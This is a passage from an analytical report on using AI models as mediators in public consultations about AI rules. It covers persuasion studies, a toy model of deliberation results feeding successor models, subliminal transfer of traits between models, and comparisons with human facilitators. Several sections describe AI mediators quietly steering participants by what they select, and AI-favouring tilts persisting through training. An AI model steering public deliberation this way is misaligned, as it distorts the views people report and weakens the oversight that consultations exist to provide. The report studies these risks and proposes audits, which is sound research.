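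A model may be able to sway people without giving reasons. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. People probably defer more readily about vague impressions of faces than about abortion. But many have never thought about how a chatbot should respond to a shutdown request, and their opinions on that might be nearly as easy to change as their impressions of faces.

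Advice can also have no measurable effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants in a lottery decided how much of a £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, while others discussed it with another person or decided alone. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they decided to give. Having real money at stake may have made them stick more firmly to their own view, whereas participants approving a rule about AI have no money at stake.

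Telling people the mediator is an AI probably won't solve the problem. A disclaimer did not protect users of the biased writing assistant. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 UK policy issues. A plain AI label made little difference, but showing people the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions before the conversation reduced persuasion on every issue, by at least two percentage points. But a mediator with an accidental tilt has no such aim to disclose. Its instructions would probably be to stay neutral, and participants who read them might trust it more than they should.

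### Better information or steering

The fourth condition can't be so strict that it forbids a mediator from changing anyone's views, since deliberation is supposed to let people change their minds. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* likewise says that a chatbot rewarded for leaving users' views alone might keep them from changing their minds when they want to. But *Deliberative Democracy and Incompatibilities of Choice Norms* warns that changes of mind may also result from "undesirable intrusions into the free expression of opinions", and treats the secret ballot as an important protection.

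Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction is enough for clear cases. For example, a participant might switch from draft A to draft B after the mediator says that a model managing hospital medication needs a minute to hand over safely. The participant has gained relevant information if the claim is true, but the mediator has deceived them if it is false.

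The selection of questions is harder to classify. An interviewer could ask three questions about emergencies and none about models that ignore their operators. Each question might be fair, and every fact in it true, but the participant would still have heard mainly one side. A mediator can steer people this way without deceiving them, so an accuracy check alone would not catch it.

Participants' sense of having learned something isn't a reliable guide. In the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than people who heard the case against it did, and they reported more trust in AI. Instructing the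 model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the change in belief.

The corrections suggest a test for mediators. After participants approve a draft, organisers could show some of them the comments and arguments that the mediator left out, then ask again whether they approve. If approval stayed about the same, the mediator probably hadn't steered them by what it selected. If it dropped sharply, their first approval was a weak check on the mediator.

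Another approach is to compare the mediator's influence with that of a process people already regard as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a set of questions, studies balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. People who disagree about which direction opinion should move might still agree that deliberative polling is a legitimate way to move it.

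Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six leading models. Nobody told the models to persuade, so this is the experiment most like an ordinary AI interview. About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same questions. A control group that talked to the models about travel showed no such pattern.

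Half of the 12 topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and the similarity held there too. It should have been weaker on these topics if the models had consistently pushed people towards positions that favour AI and the polls had not. But results that match on average could still be tilted on a few proposals, possibly the ones that matter most to a developer. The benchmark for these topics also comes from the Community Forum of Meta, which makes chatbots itself.

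The resemblance to deliberative polls was also incomplete. People's opinions moved closer together in the original polls but slightly further apart after the conversations with models, although the change after the conversations did not differ significantly from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues caution that two processes can produce similar shifts for different reasons, and they advise developers against training models to match the polls.

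An AI might influence people less if it only asked questions. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in October 2026. Before a discussion in groups of three, some participants spent seven minutes with a model instructed to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences and help them separate what they knew from what they assumed. Others wrote down their thoughts alone or watched an unrelated video.

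Groups that had talked to the model later had better discussions, with more developed reasons, than groups that had watched the video. About 62% of them scored above the typical video group. A copy of the same model, Gemma 4, scored the discussions. This is mildly circular, because people who have just talked to Gemma may write in a way that Gemma scores highly. Li and colleagues reduced this worry by checking the scores against a second Google model and against human judgements of 108 messages.

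Talking to the model also affected when people changed their opinions. During the reflection stage, 30% of those who talked to it shifted their position, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the group discussion, the total amount and direction of change were almost the same in all three conditions. For example, participants moved on average against police use of live facial recognition, one of the three topics, whether or not they had talked to the model.

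Li and colleagues accept that the early shifts could have come from either real reflection or steering, and take the similar end results as a sign that the model did not systematically steer people. This inference seems reasonable for a model with such careful instructions, and they stress that ordinary commercial chatbots are different. The inference also depends on the group discussion that followed, in which people heard from others who disagreed and could revise what they had concluded with the AI. The Claude users Anthropic interviewed in December 2025 had no such discussion afterwards, so any views the interview shifted went straight into the results.

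## Feedback from deliberation results to later models

The fifth premise of the argument is that the result of one deliberation shapes the mediators of later ones. A simple calculation suggests that training on the results often shrinks a tilt, although people who worry about circular processes tend to assume the tilt will grow. However, the calculation leaves out the loss that would be hardest to reverse.

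### Four routes into a successor model

A successor model is a later model that learns partly from rules or data an earlier mediator helped produce. A deliberation result can reach the successor through a rule document, preference data, a judge model or published text.

The most deliberate route is the rule document. Staff turn the result into a written rule and train the next model on it. In the clearest known case, a modest one, Anthropic added a disability rights principle to Claude's constitution after the 2023 experiment. But Claude now uses its constitution when writing and ranking training examples, so one softened sentence could influence thousands of them.

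Developers can use preference data without first drafting rules from it. Any developer could train a model directly on the rankings from OpenAI's 2025 study, with no summary step that could soften participants' views.

Judge models trained on earlier groups' rankings, such as the Habermas Machine's reward model, carry results forward less visibly. If those groups approved of vague wording, the model will score vague wording highly when it selects statements for later groups.

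Deliberation results can reach later models through published text without anyone deciding to include them. Summaries, news reports about them and released datasets all end up on the web, where developers collect training text. A single government summary is a tiny share of a training set, so it probably has little effect on a model unless many other pages repeat the same claim.

Results can also reach the next deliberation through people, without any model training. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the technical loop, in which models learn from model-written text, from a social loop, in which a community adopts wording from AI and keeps some of it. There is good evidence that this happens with vocabulary. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, review an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as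 "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. Adopting a word is a much smaller change than adopting an opinion about AI law, but the analysis shows that the social loop can work within two years.

### A mediator that pulls opinions towards one point

Tsirtsis and colleagues, whose editing experiment showed models shifting the opinions in single posts, also worked out what such shifts could do to a whole social network. They represent an opinion as a number x between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and the AI's rewriting of it as

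f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here m is the share of the original opinion that survives, and v is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. With m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, the AI rewrites an opinion of 0.40 as 0.46 and an opinion of 0.90 as 0.86. The same AI would therefore make a sceptical public sound more enthusiastic and an enthusiastic one less so.

In the network, each person has an innate opinion and repeatedly mixes it with their neighbours' opinions as rewritten by the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everybody and never changes its mind. The effect of a small edit can grow because the people it influences have slightly different opinions when they write their next posts, and the AI then edits those posts too.

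They derive the size of this effect for the case where everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive. If λ is the weight people keep on their innate opinion, the long-run shift in average opinion is the shift from a single edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Suppose the average innate opinion is 0.40 and the AI is the one described above. A single edit raises the average by 0.06. With λ = 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.6, so the average ends up near 0.50.

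Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with rewriting patterns estimated from Gemma's edits. In the simulations on abortion, 60% of users had the AI rewrite everything they posted. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single edit. The long-run shift was largest in absolute terms when the public was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side.

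Even with a multiplier as high as 8.9, the total shift can be small if the edit is very small. For a lighter edit (m = 0.95) among less stubborn people (λ = 0.1), the formula gives a multiplier of 6.2 but a total shift of 0.09, about the same as in the example with a multiplier of 1.6. In this version of the model, the average also can't move past the AI's neutral point, however long people keep talking.

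The setting also differs from most deliberations, since participants in Polis or the Habermas Machine don't spend 100 rounds reading one another's rewritten posts. The result seems more relevant to the public debate around a consultation, in which people may use the same few chatbots to write and to read. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that only a large user study could establish the real effect.

### What happens when the results train the next mediator

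The AI in that network never changes. The toy model below uses their linear mediator, but its AI learns from each result. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

Imagine that the public deliberates again and again about how much freedom AI systems should have, from 0 (strict limits) to 1 (few limits). The current AI model has position v, and each round has three steps:

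1. The model influences the public. People would hold the view p0 if there were no AI models, but their view is now p = s·p0 + (1 − s)v. If s = 1, models have no influence on them.
2. The model reports the public's view as r = mp + (1 − m)v.
3. The developer trains the next model, whose position is a·r + (1 − a)d. Here a is the weight of the deliberation's result, and d is the pull of all other training, such as web text that is enthusiastic about AI, or ratings from customers who dislike refusals.

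After enough rounds the model's position stops changing. Putting the first two steps into the third and solving for that position gives

v* = (a·m·s·p0 + (1 − a)d) / (1 − a + a·m·s)

Suppose the public's own view is p0 = 0.40, other training pulls towards d = 0.70, and m = 0.8. The reported view then settles as follows:

| | No training on the results (a = 0) | Results have half the weight (a = 0.5) |
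|---|---|---|
| Models don't influence the public (s = 1) | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Models strongly influence the public (s = 0.3) | 0.63 | 0.58 |

For the top right cell, v* is 0.51 / 0.90, or about 0.57, and the report is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.43.

Training on the results brings the report closer to the public's own view in both rows. Even a tilted report is nearer to that view than the rest of the training is, so giving it more weight helps. The remaining error is

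r* − p0 = (1 − ms) × (1 − a)(d − p0) / (1 − a + a·m·s)

which shrinks as a rises. If the developer trained on nothing but the results, the error would disappear eventually, provided people kept some opinion of their own.

The harm in this model comes from other training and from AI models' influence on the public. If other training agreed with the public (d = 0.40), every cell in the table would be 0.40. With these numbers, the influence on the public matters most. It adds at least 0.15 to the reported view, while training on the results removes 0.03 to 0.05.

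A more faithful mediator would barely help in the bottom row. With m = 1 it would report exactly what people said, but the result would still be 0.56 because people's views would have moved. Checking the report against the comments wouldn't reveal much of this shift. In the bottom right cell, the comments average 0.57 and the report is 0.58, so an auditor would find the report very accurate. In the cell above, the gap between comments and report is about twice as large, even though the report is much closer to what people would have thought without AI.

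This movement may not be harmful. People who learn something true from a chatbot should perhaps change their minds, and the formula does not distinguish good information from steering.

It also assumes that p0 never changes. If each round instead starts from the opinions people held at the end of the previous one, both the public and the models drift all the way to 0.70, as long as models have any influence on the public and other training has any weight. The reassuring result therefore depends on people continually getting opinions from somewhere other than AI, such as their own experience or arguments with friends.

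### Whether such loops settle on what people think

Mathematical work on retraining supports the reassuring part of this. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies models that influence the data their successors learn from. For instance, a video site may use predictions of how long people will watch each video to choose which ones to promote, and promotion affects how long people watch them. Hardt proves that suitably controlled retraining converges on the direction of the signal that does not depend on the model, even if the model's own influence is far stronger. In the video example, that signal might be the quality of the videos.

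Hardt considers language models trained on a mix of fresh human text and text from the latest model. If 10% of the training set is fresh each time, every round keeps 90% of the earlier error, and less than a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. The error shrinks far more slowly if developers also keep all their old data. With the same 10% share of fresh text in each new batch, and a first dataset about the size of one batch, reducing the error to a tenth would take billions of rounds, so an early tilt would in practice persist.

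These results apply to idealised training with unlimited data, and they don't show that the stable influence will be the public. A commercial pressure that stays constant from one model to the next is just as stable as public opinion, which is why the toy model settles at 0.57 in the top row instead of 0.40.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, are much more pessimistic. They define lock-in as a state in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. In their formal model, people make noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and also consult an AI, which forms its belief from theirs. Each person treats the AI as an independent source and so counts their own opinion twice. The AI learns from the double-counted opinion and passes it on, and people count it again.

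With N − 1 people, the group becomes certain of a false answer whenever

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

where λ1 is how far the AI trusts each person and λ2 is how far each person trusts the AI. With 100 people, it is enough for both to be slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that larger groups don't automatically cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are more of them.

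The toy model has no such threshold because the public's own view keeps the same weight in every round. In the lock-in model, recycled beliefs make everyone more confident, until new evidence hardly changes their views. Something similar could happen in a deliberation if a mediator told people that "most participants favour oversight" and they took this as a new reason to favour it. Participants who knew that the statement was based partly on their own answers might discount it.

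Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is weak evidence about people. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), an agent's starting opinion had a weight of at most 0.04 in how its opinion developed, compared with 0.17 to 0.37 for the pull towards the model's built-in opinion. The toy model drifts when agents keep this little of their starting opinions. People often hold on to theirs, so simulations with language models may exaggerate lock-in among people.

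The third part of the study used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how diverse they were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if models learn from users and then narrow users' ideas, diversity should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer data arrives.

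On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could examine, although the result for one of them depended on the measure. Over the long term, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the team followed individual heavy users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

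Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. New versions also have different strengths, so people may have used them for different tasks. What people type into a chatbot only roughly reflects what they believe, and their views could become less varied without shifting in AI's favour. The results give some reason to think s is below 1 in the real world, but they aren't enough to estimate its value.

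### Preferences that persist through training

The toy model also assumes that training places the next model exactly at the weighted average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that it often doesn't. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree, and built training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They then used several methods to train three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

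On the questions in the training data, every method made the models more one-sided than the data. If 60% of the answers came from one group, the model sided with that group on more than 60% of the questions. The models also showed a weaker form of this preference on questions outside the training set. Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration but not the preference.

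This is the same majority exaggeration, but it happens in training instead of summarising. In the toy model, where the public leans towards strict limits and the reported value is 0.43, it would pull the next model towards stricter limits than the public wants. People worried about a tilt in favour of AI expect the opposite.

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove preferences that a model already had. Retraining the model to imitate a balanced set of answers worked. Training on balanced pairs of better and worse answers left the old preference almost intact, so a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing answers. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture of answers restored the balance. An early preference might therefore remain even after an accurate later consultation if the developer keeps adjusting the same model. If the developer starts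 from a new base model, the preference can remain only in the data.

Cloud and co-workers reported in 2025 that a model could pass on a trait through unrelated text, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. If this also worked for opinions about AI, a mediator's summaries could pass on a preference to models trained on them, even if no reader would find that preference in the text.

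Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in the open-weight models it studied, the effect depended on LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model, and usually when they changed the instructions between training and testing. One student model named wolves 9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50% of the time with the instructions used in training and 13% of the time with no instructions.

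Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they trained the whole model, using much smaller models and a different optimiser. They also tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be. A run counted as a success if the student's preference for the animal was higher than in every comparison model:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical rise in the preference, successful runs only |
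|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

So relatedness between teacher and student models makes a great difference, though it isn't strictly necessary. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) likewise reports that the transfer of preferences is weaker and less stable between model families. Longer training could strengthen the effect, but it also made the student models worse at ordinary language.

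For deliberation, the volume of text probably matters most. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each dataset, while a consultation produces one summary. The risk is more serious when a developer has the mediator, or a closely related model, write training examples in bulk from the resulting rules. Liu and colleagues tested a case closer to this one. Small models learned from a teacher model's work on ordinary tasks, with no opinion questions, and still picked up the teacher's political or religious leanings. Nobody seems to have tested whether a mediator's preference about AI regulation passes to its successor in this way.

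### Options that nobody asks about again

The toy model's most serious limitation is that it tracks only one number. The question is the same in every round, so the public's own view can pull the result back each time. But in a real process, one round can remove an option from the next.

Suppose a mediator merges "AI should never control humans" into a rule about meaningful oversight, and the next consultation asks people how much oversight they want. Someone who wants a ban can ask for a lot of oversight, but the result won't show that anyone wanted a ban. The average might look stable from one round to the next. Hardt's results on language models also don't cover this case, because they require every relevant context to stay represented in the data.

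Research on model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on model-written text, shows how such losses happen. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage in which models lose rare patterns while their average performance still looks fine. Sampling alone can cause this. If one comment in 100 asks for a ban, and a model generates 100 new comments that each have a 1% chance of asking for one, there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none does. In that case, a later model trained only on those comments can't recover the idea. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that this repeated training disproportionately harms the representation of minority groups.

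Fresh human data prevents much of this, and the same paper cites several studies in which keeping old data also prevented complete collapse. However, keeping old data preserves an early bias along with the rare views. Deliberation has an advantage over most recursive training because each round brings in new people who may hold the missing opinion.

They need a way to express it, though, and organisers tend to start from existing material. In 2023, the organisers based some starter statements on Anthropic's existing rules. If a later consultation took its starter statements from the 2023 public constitution, which omits the dispute between the common good and individual liberty, participants would not see that dispute unless somebody raised it again.

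## AI mediators compared with human facilitators and drafters

An AI mediator that biases results may still be a better choice than a human who would bias them more. Human facilitators choose who speaks next, which remarks to follow up and what to write down, and they usually have their own opinions. Few experiments have measured how much this affects results, and their findings range from no detectable effect to a very large one.

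### How far human facilitators move a group

*The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) reports a field experiment at a national forum on economic priorities that the UN Development Programme organised in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off Central Africa. The discussion leaders were drawn at random from civil society leaders and public officials, and some were randomly chosen to lead more than one group. If one leader's groups gave more similar answers than chance would explain, the leader was the likely cause.

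*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports that leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes. Opinions also moved towards the leaders' views. The researchers recorded those views a week after the forum, so the groups may have persuaded the leaders. Humphreys and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the leaders would have had to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

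Leaders who disagreed with one another pushed their groups in different directions. Some of their influence would have cancelled out in the total, so the national result was not necessarily wrong by a third.

Spada and Vreeland assigned the moderators' opinions at random, which removed the doubt about who persuaded whom. In 2007, 107 Yale students on a politics course discussed their own coursework in 24 small groups, moderated by twelve graduate students, and then voted by secret ballot. The result bound the whole class, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment. In some groups the moderator read three short statements in favour of one option, nodded at students who agreed and shook their head at those who didn't, while in others the moderator read three neutral statements.

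In the first vote, 17% of students with a neutral moderator chose a long final paper over several short ones. Support for the long paper was about 20 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for it. In the second vote, 94% of students with a neutral moderator wanted a midterm and a final exam instead of one cumulative exam. Support for two exams was about 20 points lower when the moderator argued for the single exam. Arguing for the option that was already popular had smaller and less certain effects, partly because few students were left to persuade.

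The moderators who took sides said afterwards that the script made them feel paralysed and unable to influence anyone, so people can evidently sway a group without noticing it.

A rule about taking turns may also have mattered. Some groups had to let everyone speak once before anyone spoke twice. This raised support for the less popular option by 17 points in the first vote but had no clear effect in the second.

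Undergraduates choosing their coursework may be easier to sway than adults discussing abortion, and a good facilitator doesn't argue for one side. But real moderators can behave much worse than the ones at Yale. At meetings of a participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the two researchers had seen moderators interrupt people, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten participants.

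Careful organisers may be able to avoid most of this influence. In Tanzania, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss how the country should use its natural gas revenues. Participants heard from experts and met in small groups, and the researchers found no evidence that facilitators had affected the results. Spada and Vreeland also cite an experiment in which active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view, had no robust effect on people's opinions. São Tomé's discussion leaders may have had so much more influence because they included public officials, who probably had firm views about public spending.

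Drafters have discretion as well. At France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met in 2019 and 2020, 150 randomly selected people proposed ways to cut emissions, and a committee of legal experts helped turn the proposals into legal language. A lawyer who turns "ban these adverts" into a clause has to decide what counts as an advert, much as Anthropic's staff had to decide in 2023 what to do with the word "never". The convention had only one legal committee, so nobody can measure how different the text would have been with another. Facilitators' influence can be tested much better when they are randomly assigned to groups.

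### The Habermas Machine against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared human drafters directly with the Habermas Machine in 75 groups of six people. They picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised them a "generous financial bonus" for each statement their group preferred. The other members saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

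The human statement won 44 times out of 100, even though the machine had large advantages. It could write many candidates, predict how each participant would rank them and submit the likely winner, while the person wrote a single statement in a few minutes. The machine's statements were also longer (an average of 126 words against 105), and length affected the ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

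The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer than the human mediators', better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The last finding suggests that some human mediators tilted the text towards their own views. But the raters saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised people's opinions or in whether they included the minority view. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the machine wrote well than that it was fairer.

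Tessler and colleagues describe their human mediators as "incentivized but nonprofessional". A professional facilitator would normally talk to participants, ask what they meant and bring back a revised draft. The human mediators had no critique round, so the experiment didn't test that part of the job. To find out whether AI outperforms professionals, researchers would need to give experienced facilitators the same participants and critiques as the AI, and enough time to use them.

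The 56% also applies only to the Habermas Machine, a specially trained system. Tessler and colleagues found signs that it did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose model prompted to do the same task. Both are now old, and a current chatbot might beat either of them, but an organiser who pastes comments into a chatbot can't assume it would do as well against people as the Habermas Machine did.

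Some of the machine's benefits may come from its procedure, in which each person writes privately to a mediator who then proposes a text. Groups' opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that the procedure may bring people together whoever writes the text.

*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a test of automated moderation in a more realistic setting, a Finnish Citizens' Parliament in which 671 people discussed drug policy and fuel prices in groups of about ten. The researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. They expected opinions and knowledge to change by similar amounts in all three settings. In Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, Kaisa Herne,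 one of the organisers, calls automated moderation viable and considerably less expensive. This is encouraging for the use of automated moderators to run discussions, but running a discussion gives a moderator less influence over the reported result than writing that result would.

### Who agrees to take part

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they had already agreed to take part. A public consultation also has to attract people who might refuse.

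*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read about six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising comments or checking facts. The researchers randomly described three as done by AI and three as done by people. When AI did the task, respondents were less interested in joining and expected a lower-quality discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty.

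The penalty was fairly small. Interest fell by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), and expected quality fell by 0.29 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations. But people were especially wary of AI that summarises content, structures arguments or combines opinions, the tasks organisers most want to give it. They rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking.

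People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no penalty, while people who saw large risks showed a larger one. This might not bias a consultation about bus routes much, but in a consultation about AI it could remove people from one side of the debate.

Suppose the public is evenly split between AI enthusiasts and sceptics. If 20% of the enthusiasts accept an invitation but only 15% of the sceptics do, enthusiasts will make up 57% of the participants. A perfectly faithful mediator would report that most participants are enthusiastic about AI. Comparing its summary with the comments wouldn't reveal that sceptics were underrepresented, because those who declined wrote no comments.

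The survey was about hypothetical events, and people often don't attend events they said they would. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also suggest that people may become more supportive of AI mediation after trying it. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) partly supports this. In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, a bot joined some of the ten-minute group discussions and suggested arguments that began "Have you considered". Discussions with the bot covered a wider range of arguments, even when it was labelled as AI. But the participants had already joined a discussion, so the result doesn't show that sceptics would accept an invitation.

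### Why fifty copies of a model do not cancel out

A large consultation might use fifty human facilitators or fifty copies of one model. Even if each copy were as accurate as each person, the combined results could differ greatly, because copies tend to make the same errors while people make different ones.

Suppose facilitators' opinions cause them to misreport public support for a ban on AI tutors, typically by 10 percentage points, some too high and others too low. If their errors are independent, averaging the reports divides the typical error by the square root of the number of facilitators. With fifty facilitators, it falls to 10 / √50, or about 1.4 points. Fifty copies of a model all have the same leaning, so averaging their reports removes chance differences between them but still leaves an error of about 10 points.

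Real facilitators aren't fully independent. They may have had the same training, or come from the same social class. If ρ is the correlation between any two mediators' errors, σ is the typical error of one mediator and n is the number of mediators, the typical error of the average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ = 10, some invented correlations give these results:

| Mediators | Correlation (ρ) | Typical error of the average |
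|---|---|---|
| 50 independent facilitators | 0 | 1.4 points |
| 50 facilitators with slightly similar leanings | 0.1 | 3.4 points |
| 4 models from different companies | 0.5 | 7.9 points |
| 50 copies of one model | 1 | 10 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between human facilitators' errors more than doubles the error for people, and hiring more facilitators could never bring it below about 3.2 points. Using several companies' models, as Canada did, helps less if the models' errors are related. The editing experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest they are, because models from different companies produced similar opinions and slanted texts in similar ways.

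Human facilitators can lose their independence too. Spada and Vreeland found no differences between their twelve moderators, probably because they all read from scripts, but the scripts shifted votes by about 20 points. Fifty facilitators who follow one agency's slanted briefing would behave rather like fifty copies of one AI model.

Averaging across facilitators also improves only the overall result. A group with a domineering facilitator still has a bad discussion, even if another group's facilitator pushes just as hard for the opposite view. If a single team writes the final report, its leaning affects the whole text, however many facilitators there were. Having many independent people is therefore most useful in interviews and small-group discussions and least useful in final drafting, where the realistic choice is often between one model and one small team.

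Identical errors have the advantage of being easier to find. If a model writes fifty reports and always overstates support by 10 points, one good test can reveal the error, and the organiser can then correct every report. If fifty people wrote the reports, each person would have to be tested separately.

### Whether a model is easier to audit

The main differences between human and AI mediators don't all favour the same side:

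| | Human facilitators and drafters | AI mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Size of tilt | From none detected in Tanzania to about 20 points at Yale | Depends on the model, topic and instructions; not yet compared with professionals on the same comments |
| Errors across mediators | Partly independent, unless they share a script | The same leaning in every copy, and related leanings across companies |
| Scale | Several minutes for each group statement | Seconds for each statement, and thousands of comments at once |
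| Accountability | Organisers can question or dismiss them | Rests with the organiser and the developer |
| Repeating a run with one thing changed | Rarely possible | Easy for summaries, with access to the model and its instructions |
| Stake in rules about AI | Differs between people, and AI may threaten their jobs | Developers may train the model on the rules, and its maker may have to pay for them |

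The best argument for AI mediators is that they can be tested repeatedly. A model can be given paired sets of comments that differ only in whether they concern AI or people, but the same test wouldn't work on a person, who would remember the first set. Learning how much leaders mattered in São Tomé took a national forum, many groups and random assignment, and the results couldn't show what any one leader would have reported under different conditions.

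Some systems also have parts that people can inspect and change separately, such as the Habermas Machine's voting rule, whereas people can't replace a single rule in a human facilitator's thinking.

This argument has two weaknesses. Outsiders often can't run such an audit because, as in Canada's consultation, they don't have the model's instructions. They can question a human facilitator without anyone's permission, but they may learn little, since facilitators can be unaware of their own influence, as the Yale moderators were. The method also works less well for interviews than for summaries, because a person interviewed a second time has already thought about the questions.

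The other weakness is that an audit finds only the problems someone thought to test for. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper concedes that language models' opacity and unpredictability can undermine the legitimacy of their output. It proposes designing fairness into the system and monitoring it continuously with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A public body using these tools would still need staff who could tell whether the tools worked. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-supported deliberation in ways that serve democracy.

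That gap also affects accountability. A facilitator who threatens a participant is clearly to blame, but if a model leaves out most of the complaints about automated hiring, the organiser may blame the developer, and the developer may blame the organiser's instructions. Someone is still responsible, but a participant might struggle to find out who.

### Whether people are owed a human listener

Some objections to AI mediators would apply even if their summaries were perfect. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, the political theorist Lowry Pressly considers what people may lose and gain when machines become partners in democratic deliberation.

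The case for a human listener starts from the idea that citizens deliberate as equals. Someone might tell a neighbour that an automated system rejected their job application. The neighbour could have been the one rejected, will live under whatever law results, and may have to explain themselves if they dismiss the complaint. When they take it seriously, they treat the applicant's reasons as no less important than their own. A model could write a kinder and more accurate reply, but it could never have been in the applicant's position and doesn't have to face the applicant next week. The critique of the Habermas Machine on BLOG@CACM likewise argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation.

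Defenders of AI mediation can answer that a mediator isn't supposed to be a partner. People who write to a minister want the minister to consider their letter, and they don't mind that a machine sorted the post. Without AI, most comments in a large consultation may also go unread, or a tired official may skim them. Tessler and colleagues add that their procedure can avoid some problems of meeting in person, such as the pressure to say what sounds acceptable and some people speaking more than others. A human mediator who collected opinions privately could offer the same protection, but to far fewer people.

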